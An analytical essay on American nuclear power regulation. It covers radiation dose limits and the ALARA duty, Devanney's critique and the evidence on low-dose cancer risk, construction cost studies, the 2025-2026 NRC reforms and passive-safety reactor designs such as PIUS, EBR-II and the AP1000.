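Only the emergency-cooling rule clearly involved a tradeoff between safety and the electricity a given plant could produce. The other measures mostly added expense and delay, which can still mean less nuclear power if utilities stop ordering reactors. Regulators sometimes loosened one control because they had tightened another, as when they allowed reactors with better safeguards to be built closer to cities.

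The complaint that regulation kept getting stricter fits the 1970s best. Regulators issued most of their guides to meeting the reactor rules between 1970 and 1978, and they often changed their demands while plants were under construction, making little attempt to weigh costs against benefits. Some of the burden had nothing to do with accidents. After a 1971 court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, the AEC had to review the environmental effects of reactors much more thoroughly, and it stopped licensing for 18 months while it worked out how to do so.

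The idea of a single dial is least helpful for understanding Three Mile Island. Stricter or looser assumptions about a break in the largest pipe would have made no difference to whether the accident happened. Warning the operators that the same kind of valve had already stuck at another plant might have saved the reactor at almost no cost. In the first section's terms, the plant was well inside the frontier, and regulators and owners had missed a cheap improvement while working on an expensive one.

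The legal position after 1988 fits the British model, except that the American limit on risk is not numerical. Reactors must meet the limit, and regulators weigh the cost of any further reduction in risk against its benefit. The AEC had already treated the limit as fixed in 1973, when it refused to balance risk against need. But for most of the period, regulators insisted on adequate protection and then often demanded more without asking whether it was worth the cost. By the time a lasting rule required them to compare costs and benefits, no American utility had ordered a reactor for ten years.

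## Radiation limits, the duty to go lower, and the cost of nuclear power

Since the 1970s, American nuclear plants that already meet the legal radiation limits have had to keep reducing doses as far as is reasonable. Several writers blame this duty for making nuclear power unaffordable. The dial metaphor fits here better than anywhere else in reactor regulation, because dose is a single number, regulators assume that a lower dose is always safer, and the duty has no stated end point.

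### A limit, and a duty below it

A nuclear plant may expose a member of the public to at most 0.1 rem (1 millisievert) a year, a fiftieth of the 5 rem allowed for a worker. Fixed limits work well for harms that have a threshold, such as radiation burns. These burns don't occur below a certain dose, so a limit safely beneath it prevents them.

Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), cancer has no such threshold. The NRC's 2026 proposal to revise its radiation rules uses a risk of 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each rem. At that rate, the model predicts five deaths if 10,000 people each receive 1 rem, and also if 10 million people each receive 0.001 rem, roughly a day's dose from natural sources. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, advises against predicting deaths from such tiny doses.

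If every dose does some harm, a limit only marks the most harm that regulators will allow. A cheap shield that halved a worker's dose would be worth adding even if the dose was already just below the limit. The ICRP therefore recommended in 1959 that people keep exposure as low as practicable, with due regard to society's need for energy. The Atomic Energy Commission proposed a similar duty for reactors in 1971, and the NRC adopted it in 1975 with the wording "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

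The effect of this duty depends on what "reasonably" means. Suppose a maintenance crew receives 8 person-rem a year, which could be 1 rem each for 8 workers or 0.1 rem each for 80. Four measures are available, each of which costs $10,000 a year and halves the remaining dose. The last column uses the NRC's value of $5,200 per person-rem avoided.

| Measure | Crew's dose afterwards | Dose avoided | Value of the dose avoided |
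|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 person-rem | 4 person-rem | $20,800 |
| Second | 2 person-rem | 2 person-rem | $10,400 |
| Third | 1 person-rem | 1 person-rem | $5,200 |
| Fourth | 0.5 person-rem | 0.5 person-rem | $2,600 |

An owner who uses the $5,200 figure buys two measures and stops. Without that figure, an inspector can always ask for another, since each one costs no more than the last and halves the remaining dose. No inspector checks whether a plant has cut doses too far, so the only pressure is to cut them further.

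### Devanney's argument

Jack Devanney, an engineer who worked on oil tankers before founding the reactor company ThorCon, makes the fullest case against this system in his book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*. As a reactor developer, he stands to gain from looser rules. Crawford (2021) summarises the book at length.

Devanney's first premise is that LNT greatly overstates the harm from low doses, because cells can repair damaged DNA if the damage comes slowly enough. His second, in *ALARA*, is that regulators ask "can you afford the reduction?" rather than whether a reduction in dose is worth its cost. Any requirement therefore counts as reasonable to them if nuclear power can still compete with other sources of electricity. His third premise is that regulators hardly ever undo a rule.

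Devanney concludes that regulation cancels out any savings. If a company finds a cheaper way to build a reactor, regulators can demand more safety until nuclear power again costs as much as its rivals. Investors then have no reason to pay for better designs. Peltzman's drivers did the reverse, driving faster when their cars became safer. If Devanney is right, engineers can keep moving the frontier, but the public will receive all the gains as lower doses, whether or not lower doses are worth having.

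He uses the same mechanism to explain the 1970s. Oil prices tripled between 1969 and 1973, which made coal and nuclear power more attractive. Coal became more expensive as miners' wages rose and companies opened poorer mines. Nuclear companies, in a hurry to build, stopped resisting new requirements. When coal became cheaper again after 1980, the requirements remained, and nuclear power could not compete.

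The Sequoyah plant in Tennessee is one of his main examples. Its owner began construction in 1968 and expected to finish in 1973 for $300 million. In 1974 Congress's audit office counted 23 changes in which workers had to add a component, or tear one out and rebuild it, to meet new requirements. The plant opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1973 and 1981, so the inflation-adjusted cost was nearly three times the estimate.

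Nuclear plants also took more material and labor to build during the 1970s. A plant that needed 670,000 yards of cable in 1973 needed 1,267,000 by 1978. Devanney blames this increase on a ban on multiplexing, which lets many signals share one wire, and says multiplexing would have been cheaper and safer. Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* (2025) reports that the concrete in a typical plant rose from 90,000 to 162,000 cubic yards between 1973 and 1980. Construction labor per kilowatt of capacity tripled from 1972 to 1980.

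South Korea is Devanney's main evidence that none of this was inevitable. Korean companies could still build a reactor for about $2.50 per watt in 2013, or $2.5 billion for a 1,000-megawatt plant. He estimates that a plant built at that price can sell electricity for 3.5 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than coal. American plants cost two to three times as much to build.

### Do small doses cause cancer?

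The best recent evidence on low doses comes from INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. David Richardson and colleagues published its latest results in the *BMJ* in 2023. They followed 309,932 workers whose employers had measured their doses with badges, and matched those doses to death records. By the end of the study 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers, which exclude leukaemia and other blood cancers.

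The rate of death from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. (For the kind of radiation these workers mostly received, one gray is about one sievert.) A total dose of 100 millisieverts, which is two years at the American limit for workers, would raise a worker's rate by about 5%. Among workers whose total dose was below 100 milligrays, the increase per gray was about twice as large. Below 20 milligrays, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether there was any effect.

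Works in Progress has two main objections. First, the study counts only the dose from work, though some sites have much higher natural radiation than others. Second, the comparison group, workers who received less than 5 milligrays, probably includes many office staff, who tend to be richer and healthier. The magazine says cancer deaths jump by 6% in the next group, which received 5 to 10 milligrays, and then stay flat up to 300 milligrays. A jump at such a low dose is hard to explain by radiation.

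Natural radiation would distort the slope only if background doses were related to the doses people received at work, so that objection is weaker than it looks. The objection about office staff is stronger, and a jump at the bottom of the dose range could also explain why the slope is steeper at low doses. But the researchers compared workers of similar socioeconomic status, and leaving out lung cancer, which smoking often causes, made only a modest difference. So INWORKS is good evidence that a total of around 100 millisieverts, received slowly, causes some cancers, but it provides little evidence about the effect of 1 millisievert.

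Critics of LNT also point to exposed groups who seem unharmed. Researchers at Johns Hopkins found no extra cancer from radiation among American nuclear shipyard workers, first in a study of 70,000 people and then in one of more than 372,000. People in parts of Kerala, India, receive up to 35 millisieverts a year from natural sources without a detectable excess of cancer. In Taiwan, about 10,000 people lived in flats built with radioactive steel, and several studies found that they had less cancer overall than expected. But a 2008 follow-up by Hwang and colleagues found that leukaemia among the residents rose with dose.

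Such studies can't easily show that a small dose is harmless, because cancer is so common. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. At the NRC's risk figure, 10 millisieverts would raise this to 20.05%. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would have to follow about 5 million exposed and 5 million unexposed people until they died. For 100 millisieverts, about 50,000 in each group would be enough. We should therefore expect a study to find nothing at 10 millisieverts whether LNT is right or wrong.

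Devanney also cites Albert Stevens, whom doctors injected with plutonium in an experiment after wrongly diagnosing him with terminal cancer. Stevens received 64 sieverts over more than twenty years and died of heart failure at 79. A tenth of that dose, received all at once, would have killed him. The case shows that the body can survive slow exposure to an enormous total dose, but we can't learn much about cancer rates from one man. The ICRP already allows for slow exposure by assuming that it does half as much harm per unit of dose.

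Devanney proposes replacing LNT with an S-shaped curve, on which every dose carries some risk but very low doses carry far less than LNT predicts. The NRC cites a 2020 review of the low-dose evidence, which concluded that any threshold is unlikely to be above 1 rem (10 millisieverts), a fifth of a worker's annual limit. On current evidence, Devanney's first premise is plausible for a reactor's neighbours, whose doses are very low, but doubtful for a worker near that limit.

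### What "reasonable" costs

If regulators put a price on dose, much less depends on whether LNT is right. The NRC multiplies the value of a statistical life by the risk of fatal cancer per rem, which gives a price of $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. At a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, that is about $10.4 million per death prevented, fairly close to the Department of Transportation's figure.

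An example in Works in Progress shows how little LNT requires when someone applies such a price. In 2013, GE Hitachi applied to build three reactors in Wales, using a design already in operation in Japan. During a four-and-a-half-year review, the British regulator asked for filters on every heating, ventilation and air-conditioning duct in the reactor and turbine buildings. GE Hitachi calculated that in normal operation the filters would reduce exposure by 0.0001 millisieverts a year, about the dose from eating one banana. If 1,000 people each avoided that dose every year for 60 years, they would avoid 0.6 person-rem in total, worth $3,120 at the American price. An official who believed completely in LNT but used that price would have rejected the filters on those grounds.

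As written, the American ALARA rules weigh costs against benefits, contrary to Devanney's claim. When the NRC adopted the duty in 1975, it told owners to add equipment to clean up a reactor's releases if the equipment would reduce the dose to people within 50 miles for less than $1,000 per person-rem (about $6,000 in today's money). Under this test an owner could refuse a measure it could easily afford, although Works in Progress says that an applicant had to show that further equipment would make the plant unprofitable.

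He is closer to the truth about practice, especially for workers' doses, where the 1975 rule set no price. Works in Progress says that inspectors began to judge plants by how hard they pushed doses down from year to year. The NRC's 2026 proposal says much the same, that people came to expect a plant to use any available means of reducing dose, reasonable or not. American companies choose to spend widely varying amounts per person-rem, generally well above $5,200. The agency was less critical in 2021, when it rejected three petitions against LNT and ALARA and said that the duty required only reasonable measures. It changed its emphasis after a president ordered it to reconsider.

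Ted Rockwell, the engineer who called the sudden pipe break impossible, told one of the best-known stories of excessive radiation protection. At a government laboratory in Idaho, a forklift dripped slightly radioactive water along a road. Workers dug up half a mile of blacktop and sent it for expensive burial. The contractor then repaved the road with local slag that was more radioactive than the material they had removed. This was not a reasonable way to reduce cancer, but it happened at a laboratory where taxpayers paid and no customer could go elsewhere, so it is weak evidence about the price of electricity.

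### Where the money went

Even if ALARA were applied wastefully, it could explain only part of a reactor's cost. The American version covers radiation in normal operation, so it affects shielding, ventilation, room layout and the treatment of waste water and gas. Accident regulations are the source of the assumed pipe break, emergency cooling, earthquake protection and most rules about safety cables. Devanney often uses "ALARA" to mean the whole attitude of regulators. The British version also covers accidents, so the complaint that ALARA raises costs is easier to make there.

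The 23 changes at Sequoyah are hard to blame on ALARA, because auditors counted them in 1974, a year before the NRC formally adopted it. The extra cable is also hard to blame on ALARA. In March 1975 a worker with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the plant stayed shut for a year. More cable can keep one fire from disabling every safety system, so some of the increase may have been worth the money.

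ALARA now appears to cost little, since the NRC expects its whole package of radiation reforms to save the industry only about $9.53 million a year. If all the savings went to the country's 94 or so reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, while a large reactor sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year. The estimate excludes savings that the NRC could not quantify, and new designs could gain more than existing plants, whose shielding is already in place. But the savings would have to be hundreds of times larger to change whether utilities build reactors.

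The most detailed study of American construction costs, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020), uses five decades of data to break the cost of a plant into its parts. For the containment building, it also models how much quantities of material, prices, wages and productivity each contributed to the change in cost. More than half of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of labor. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. At recent plants, workers installed material at as little as a thirteenth of the rate the industry expected.

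These results don't rule out regulation as a cause of soft costs. When a rule changes halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw plans while workers wait, and accountants record the result as extra engineering and low productivity. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that later copies of a design cost more than the first. Regulation explains this only if the rules kept changing between copies, as they often did in the 1970s. At plants built since 2000, poor management and a workforce with little experience of reactors seem at least as important as changing rules.

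Comparing countries is useful because ALARA is an international principle. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. American costs rose steeply, and nearly tripled for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. French costs rose much more slowly, and South Korean costs fell as companies built more reactors. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive.

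Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied that the study was misleading. It used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if workers had built each plant in one night. It mixed small early demonstration reactors with commercial ones, which affects the cost trend, and its Korean figures came from the industry and had no independent audit. Lovering and colleagues defended overnight costs as the fairest way to compare countries with different interest rates.

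The criticism about interest is important, and it helps Devanney in one way, because overnight costs leave out much of the damage from rules that change during construction. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1979 that delaying a reactor by one month cost about $44 million in 2025 dollars, half of it interest. But the differences between countries are too large to come from interest alone. France and South Korea both accepted the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and both built large fleets at much lower cost than the United States. French regulators long settled safety questions in private talks with engineers, and the country now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. How regulators applied the duty, and whether they changed their minds during construction, mattered more than the duty itself.

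### Do regulators absorb every saving?

American utilities placed their last nuclear orders of that era in 1978, two years before the real cost of coal power began to fall, by Devanney's account. If regulators had used affordability as their test, raising requirements only until nuclear power cost as much as coal, orders should have continued until coal became cheap. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and reactors were already running far over budget. Regulators contributed to the overruns, but they did not stop raising requirements when nuclear power became as expensive as coal.

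More recent costs also contradict the claim. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, the average cost of generating nuclear electricity has fallen by more than a third since 2012, after inflation. Owners spent less on equipment, fuel and operations, and regulators did not take the savings back. Devanney thinks plants could save much more. He notes that three reactors in Spain, which normally employ 850 people, ran with 120 during the pandemic. But running for a few months, when maintenance and training can be postponed, doesn't show that so few people could run the plants for years.

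Regulators sometimes decline to tighten the rules, and sometimes relax them. In 1990 the ICRP recommended cutting the limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2. The NRC declined in 1991, and its commissioners rejected the idea when staff raised it again in 2012. In 2016 the agency dropped a broader update of its radiation rules because it considered existing protection adequate. The United States has also begun to relax the requirement for heavy restraints on pipes that might break, though this took decades of evidence about pipes, and Britain has not followed. Regulators can tighten a rule after one bad surprise, but they seem to need much more evidence to loosen it. "Ratchet" is a fair word for that difference in speed, though Devanney's version is too absolute.

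His argument therefore explains incentives much better than it explains costs. A regulator with a vague duty, who gets blamed for accidents and gets no credit for electricity, will tend to ask for too much protection. That can discourage investment even if it adds only a little to the cost of each plant. The evidence suggests that changing rules, poor productivity and bad project management raised costs much more than ALARA did, and it does not show that ALARA made nuclear power expensive.

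### The price of getting it wrong

Excessive caution about radiation can kill if it makes reactors so expensive that people build coal plants instead. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data puts deaths from accidents and air pollution at 24.6 per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where nearly all the deaths resulted from the evacuation.

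The Chernobyl number is disputed. Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists applied LNT to everyone the accident exposed and estimated about 27,000 cancer deaths. That would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.3. The table applies these rates to a 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90% of the time and produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year.

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year from one large plant |
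|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 194 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 22 |
| Nuclear, with about 27,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Nuclear, with 433 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.03 | 0.2 |

Coal is about 80 times as deadly as nuclear power, even on the estimate least favourable to nuclear. At $14.2 million per death, one coal plant does about $2.8 billion of harm a year, several times what its electricity sells for. The coal figure comes from European estimates of air pollution, and a modern plant with good filters would kill fewer people. Applying LNT would not make coal compare any better, because Gronlund's number is already based on it.

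The comparison can't show how many of these deaths radiation rules caused. In the 1970s and 1980s, coal often replaced cancelled reactors, but since about 2010 the replacement has more often been gas, and sometimes nothing was needed because demand was flat. Reactors also achieved their low death rate under strict rules, so the rate can't show that looser rules would be equally safe. But reactors could become several times more dangerous and still be far safer than coal, so a safety rule that leads a utility to choose coal almost certainly increases deaths.

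### The American reforms

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead. The order is meant to help expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. McDermott reports that the Energy Department, which runs its own laboratories and reactors, has already stopped using ALARA.

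The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposal to keep both LNT and the annual dose limits. It would keep LNT because it found no scientific consensus on a threshold and no alternative model ready to use. But it would delete the term ALARA from all its regulations and replace it with a "graded approach", in which specific duties begin at specific doses, most of which are existing thresholds. For example, an employer must train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 0.5 rem.

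Planned guidance would let owners skip any further measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem, provided that doses stay within the limits. Nobody would need to analyse public doses below 0.025 rem a year. This is close to the marginal-cost rule, with a dose limit and a threshold for analysis added.

In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh objects to an "open-ended expectation that exposure should always be reduced further". He argues that engineers can design better reactors if they know what the regulator wants. When the NRC (2026) announced the proposal, it said ALARA can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit". Miranda McGuire, speaking for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, supports the decision to keep LNT but has concerns about other parts of the proposal.

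The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the order from the start. Edwin Lyman, a physicist there, argued in 2025 that the order would compromise the NRC's independence and make a serious accident more likely, and that the industry would fail if it did not put safety first. Another worry is that without ALARA, doses will gradually rise towards the limits. The NRC replies that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, and it expects other rules and industry practice to keep doses from rising towards them.

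That reply is hard to reconcile with the agency's own numbers. At 5 in 10,000 per rem, a worker who receives 5 rem in a year has a 1-in-400 chance of dying from that year's exposure. Britain's HSE treats anything above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable, which is the risk at the ICRP's average limit of 2 rem a year. Over a 40-year career at 5 rem a year, the risk would reach about 10%. So if LNT is right, the American limit is not safe by itself, and much of workers' protection has come from the duty to go lower. The NRC agrees that ALARA has generally led to low doses.

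How much doses would rise depends on how owners use their new freedom. Existing plants could keep their current programmes, which the NRC thinks already comply. But if an owner let a worker's yearly dose rise from 0.1 to 0.5 rem, each year of exposure would add a 1-in-5,000 chance of fatal cancer. At the NRC's price, that increase would be acceptable if preventing it cost more than $2,080 a year. Whether this is fair depends partly on whether the worker gets any of the savings.

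Some limits would also become more flexible, though Nieh is right that the main numbers stay the same. Employers could plan for a worker to exceed the annual limit if the dose over several years stayed within bounds. Companies could apply for higher public limits case by case. The constraint on a plant's radioactive releases would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. By the NRC's calculation, someone who received 0.025 rem every year for 70 years would have about a 9-in-10,000 chance of fatal cancer from it, compared with 3.5 in 10,000 at 0.01 rem. Few people would receive close to that dose. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed air emissions from 412 nuclear facilities and found that none exceeded the existing 0.01 rem and that most were below a tenth of it.

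The president's deadline for the NRC's final rules was 23 November 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The NRC has finished some of them, including an October rule that lets applicants use test data from reactors overseen by the Energy Department or the military, as Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*. But it had not issued the final radiation rule by early December. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September, lists 17 February 2027 as the expected date. Until then, ALARA remains part of American law.

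### Britain keeps the duty

In 2025, a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reviewed nuclear regulation for the British government. It concluded that building a nuclear plant had come to cost more in Britain than anywhere else in the world, and it recommended a single commission to take the main regulatory decisions. The taskforce wanted regulators to apply the duty to reduce risk more proportionately, whereas the NRC wants to remove the equivalent term altogether.

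The Welsh filters suggest that this could help a good deal. Even if the owner had to spend ten times the benefit, the most that British practice requires, the reduction in everyday radiation would have justified spending only about $31,000. The regulator also wanted the filters in case of an accident, although the design already had a separate safety system for that. Any serious case for the filters therefore depended on how likely such an accident was and how much they would have reduced the harm.

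## Whether safer reactor designs offered a way out

Nearly all the disputes over pipe breaks, backfits and filters concerned reactors that are cooled by ordinary water and whose fuel melts if the cooling stops. In the 1980s a few nuclear engineers said that people could build a reactor whose fuel wouldn't melt, instead of arguing about how much safety to add to the existing kind. If they were right, both sides of the nuclear debate had overlooked a way to get more safety without giving up electricity or paying more for it.

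### A submarine engine on land

Light-water reactors use ordinary ("light") water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons, because slower neutrons split uranium more readily. Some other reactors use heavy water. In 1983, 212 of the world's 277 power reactors were light-water reactors (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, *The Second Nuclear Era*, 1984).

The light-water reactor became the standard type largely because it suited submarines. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* describes how Captain Hyman Rickover ran reactor development for both the US Navy and the AEC, and wanted a compact reactor quickly. Westinghouse built a water-cooled one for the *Nautilus*, launched in 1954. General Electric built one cooled by liquid sodium for the *Seawolf*, launched a year later, but a coolant leak cracked two steam pipes during tests, and Rickover chose water for the fleet. The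 Eisenhower administration's early budget cuts had already ended funding for the AEC's alternative civilian design, so light water was the only option left. Rickover's team therefore used a light-water reactor for the country's first civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and together lost more than $1 billion on them. By the time they stopped these sales, the industry had no comparable experience with any other type.

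The physicist Alvin Weinberg had persuaded Rickover to use water. In a passage that The Breakthrough Institute quotes, Weinberg later wrote that the Navy's reactor was developed because it was compact and simple, "not because it was cheap or inherently safer than other reactors."

A compact core is useful in a submarine, but it has little material to absorb decay heat after a shutdown. Weinberg and colleagues write that if cooling stopped in a 1,000-megawatt plant, the water would warm by about 30°C a minute even after the control rods had gone in. Backup pumps and generators therefore have to start within minutes, and they need backups of their own.

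Owners spent an average of about $150 million per plant on earthquake protection, including shock absorbers for the pipes, but Weinberg and colleagues thought it debatable whether this had made the plants safer. The shock absorbers often failed, and the pipework became so rigid that ordinary heating and cooling could overstress it.

### Two critics from inside the profession

Weinberg, who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, did not think existing reactors were dangerous. He and his colleagues considered a core-melt risk of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year acceptable for a world with 500 reactors, which could expect one melted core every 20 years. But they hoped for a "second nuclear era" with up to ten times as many reactors, and with 5,000 reactors at the same risk, there would be one every two years on average. One of their advisers, H. G. MacPherson, saw no rational basis for demanding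 safer reactors just because there were more of them. His argument holds for the neighbours of any one plant, whose risk would not change. But a single melted core in Pennsylvania had damaged the whole industry, so the worldwide rate matters too.

One way to meet a stricter goal was to add equipment. The British designers of Sizewell B started from a standard American plant and added pumps, two more diesel generators and a second containment. On paper, this made a core melt about 100 times less likely than at a typical American reactor and raised the capital cost by about 20%. Weinberg and colleagues thought such plants would be safe enough, but worried that they were becoming more complicated and expensive. They wanted someone to spend about $500 million on a prototype with passive safety, which relies on physical effects such as gravity instead of pumps and operators. They also insisted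 that it be affordable, and suggested that Sweden might pay more for safety than the United States, which had plenty of coal. So Weinberg still expected buyers of a redesigned reactor to weigh safety against cost.

In *Safe Nuclear Power* (The New Republic, 1987), Lawrence Lidsky, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, argued that Americans thought they had been debating nuclear power but had debated only the light-water reactor. Opponents had no reason to mention a better reactor, he said. The industry kept quiet because praising a safer design would imply that the existing ones weren't safe enough, and because a new design would make its factories and patents worthless. He also claimed that small, safer reactors could make electricity for less than half the cost of electricity from the plants then nearing completion.

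Lidsky (1991), in *Nuclear Power in a World With Options*, also argued that beyond some point, the extra safeguards of defence in depth make a system so complicated that it stops getting safer. A Boeing 747 with eleven engines should in theory be less likely to lose them all, but it would probably be more likely to crash. Engineers cannot fully test such safeguards in a reactor, because they would have to melt the core repeatedly under different conditions. Lidsky wanted a reactor that would let engineers stage its worst accident in public.

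### Cooling a core with nothing switched on

Weinberg and colleagues' favourite design was the Process Inherent Ultimately Safe reactor (PIUS), from the Swedish company ASEA-ATOM. Its core sits at the bottom of a hot column of water about 30 metres high, inside a deep pool of cold water. The pool contains boron, which absorbs neutrons, so pool water would stop the chain reaction if it reached the core. Openings without valves connect the column to the pool at the top and bottom.

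The pool water is at about 50°C and the water leaving the core is at about 270°C. Cold water is denser, so pressure from the pool constantly pushes its water toward the bottom of the core. In normal operation, pumps drive water through the core at the rate that balances this pressure, and the hot and cold water meet without much mixing.

If the pumps stop, the balance is lost and pool water flows into the core, where the boron ends the chain reaction. Decay heat warms the water, which rises out of the top of the column while colder water replaces it from below. If nothing cools the pool, it eventually boils and releases steam through a relief valve. The pool holds enough water to keep the core covered for about a week, and the reactor needs no pump, generator or operator during that time. A fire engine could then refill the pool.

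Reviewers worried that the boundary between hot and cold water might be unstable. If the reactor flooded whenever a pump slowed slightly, it would be very safe but a poor source of electricity. They were also unsure how much the huge concrete vessel would cost and how workers would repair equipment at the bottom of a pool. Nobody built a PIUS power station.

Lidsky preferred a small reactor cooled by helium gas, a type that had run at Jülich in West Germany since the 1960s. Its fuel consists of uranium grains less than half a millimetre across, coated in layers of carbon and silicon carbide that hold in radioactive fragments up to about 1,800°C. If all the helium escapes, heat passes through the surrounding graphite and out through the reactor's walls. According to Time's *A Chernobyl-Proof Reactor?*, the core would never get hotter than 2,900°F, or about 1,600°C.

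This works only if the reactor is small. Doubling every dimension of a core while keeping the same power per litre produces eight times as much heat, but gives the core only four times as much surface to lose it through. Lidsky put the limit at 200 to 250 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,000 for a large light-water reactor. So there is still a tradeoff between power and safety within each reactor, and the hope was that factories could make small reactors cheaply enough that the tradeoff wouldn't matter.

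Engineers at Jülich staged three full-scale loss-of-coolant tests in 1988, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Reactor Design Aims for Safety* reported the following year. But water had leaked into the reactor in 1978, and researchers later found that some of its fuel had run at least 200°C hotter than calculated. Ramana, in *The checkered operational history of high-temperature gas-cooled reactors*, examines the four German and American reactors of this type that supplied electricity to the grid and finds reasons to reject the technology altogether.

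Even enthusiasts for safer designs disagreed about which reactor could not melt down. MacPherson thought PIUS was the only proposal not open to some accident that could damage the core. Lidsky told *Time* that only the gas-cooled reactor was disaster-proof.

### The day the pumps stopped in Idaho

The best-known tests of passive safety used a third design. Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), in Idaho, had its core and main pumps in a large pool of liquid sodium. It produced 62.5 megawatts of heat, about a fiftieth as much as a large light-water reactor. On 3 April 1986, its operators ran two tests from full power in front of about 60 visitors.

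In the first test described in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987), the operators bypassed the automatic shutdowns that respond to a loss of flow, then cut power to the main pumps, as if the station had lost its electricity supply. A small battery-powered auxiliary pump stayed on. The main pumps took about 95 seconds to stop. The core's temperature peaked after about a minute and a half, then fell back towards normal as the chain reaction died away without any control rods going in.

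The researchers had calculated that, allowing for uncertainty, the hottest fuel cladding might reach 802°C, above the usual limit of 715°C. They had already heated similar fuel in furnaces to check that it could briefly survive that temperature. The coolant temperatures they measured agreed well with their predictions, and the fuel was undamaged.

For the second test, the operators stopped the flow of sodium that carried heat away to the steam generator. The sodium entering the core warmed by about 42°C, which was enough to shut the reactor down. The top of the core became cooler than it had been at full power. The normal automatic shutdown systems were on this time, but nothing triggered them.

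The reactor shut itself down mainly because its core and supports expanded as they heated, which let more neutrons escape without splitting any uranium. EBR-II's metal fuel also helped, because it conducts heat well and so runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it. The ceramic fuel in most reactors runs much hotter, so it cools a great deal when the power falls, and this cooling tends to push the power back up. Planchon and colleagues expected a reactor with ceramic fuel to do much worse in the same tests.

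The operators had taken precautions. In the first test, an extra system would have shut the reactor down if it had become too hot. They had also modified the pump controls so that the pumps would slow down gradually, because a sudden stop at high power would have required an emergency shutdown. They had switched off the motors that withdraw control rods, because a rod coming out by mistake could have overpowered the natural shutdown.

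The tests showed that one small reactor could survive two severe losses of cooling, which is more than anyone had shown for a large light-water reactor. They did not cover a surge of power, which is how the Chernobyl accident began three weeks later. Idaho National Laboratory therefore overstates their scope when it says they simulated the failures that caused the meltdowns at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

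Sodium also burns in air and reacts violently with water. In 1995 a sodium leak started a fire at Japan's Monju reactor, which then stayed shut for more than 14 years. A utility that chose sodium over water would reduce its risk of one kind of accident but increase its risk of another.

### Passive safety in Georgia

American utilities eventually bought a more modest design, Westinghouse's AP1000, a light-water reactor with passive emergency cooling. In an accident, water drains into the core from tanks above it. Steam from the core condenses on the inside of a steel containment vessel and runs back down. Water from a tank on the roof and natural airflow cool the outside of the vessel. A few valves have to open first, but the cooling then works without pumps or diesel generators for three days, after which operators have to refill the roof tank.

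These are the designers' and analysts' estimates of core damage frequency, not accident records:

| Plant | How designers reduced the risk | Estimated core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Typical older American plant | Several backup systems | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Sizewell B | More backup systems | About 1 in 900,000 |
| AP1000 | Gravity and natural circulation | About 1 in 2 million |

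Westinghouse expected the AP1000 to be cheaper as well, because it needed far fewer pumps, safety valves and cables. Georgia Power and its partners planned to build two at their Vogtle site for about $14 billion and start them in 2016 and 2017. The reactors cost more than $35 billion and began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. In South Carolina, the owners of another pair abandoned construction in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

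Passive cooling does not seem to have caused most of the overrun. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when work began, a factory delivered prefabricated sections late and with faults, and few of the workers had built a reactor before. Regulators added to the delay with a 2009 rule on airliner crashes, which led Westinghouse to redesign the outer building. France's Flamanville 3 also overran, though its designers took the opposite approach and added more backup systems. It started up 12 years late and cost about four times its original budget.

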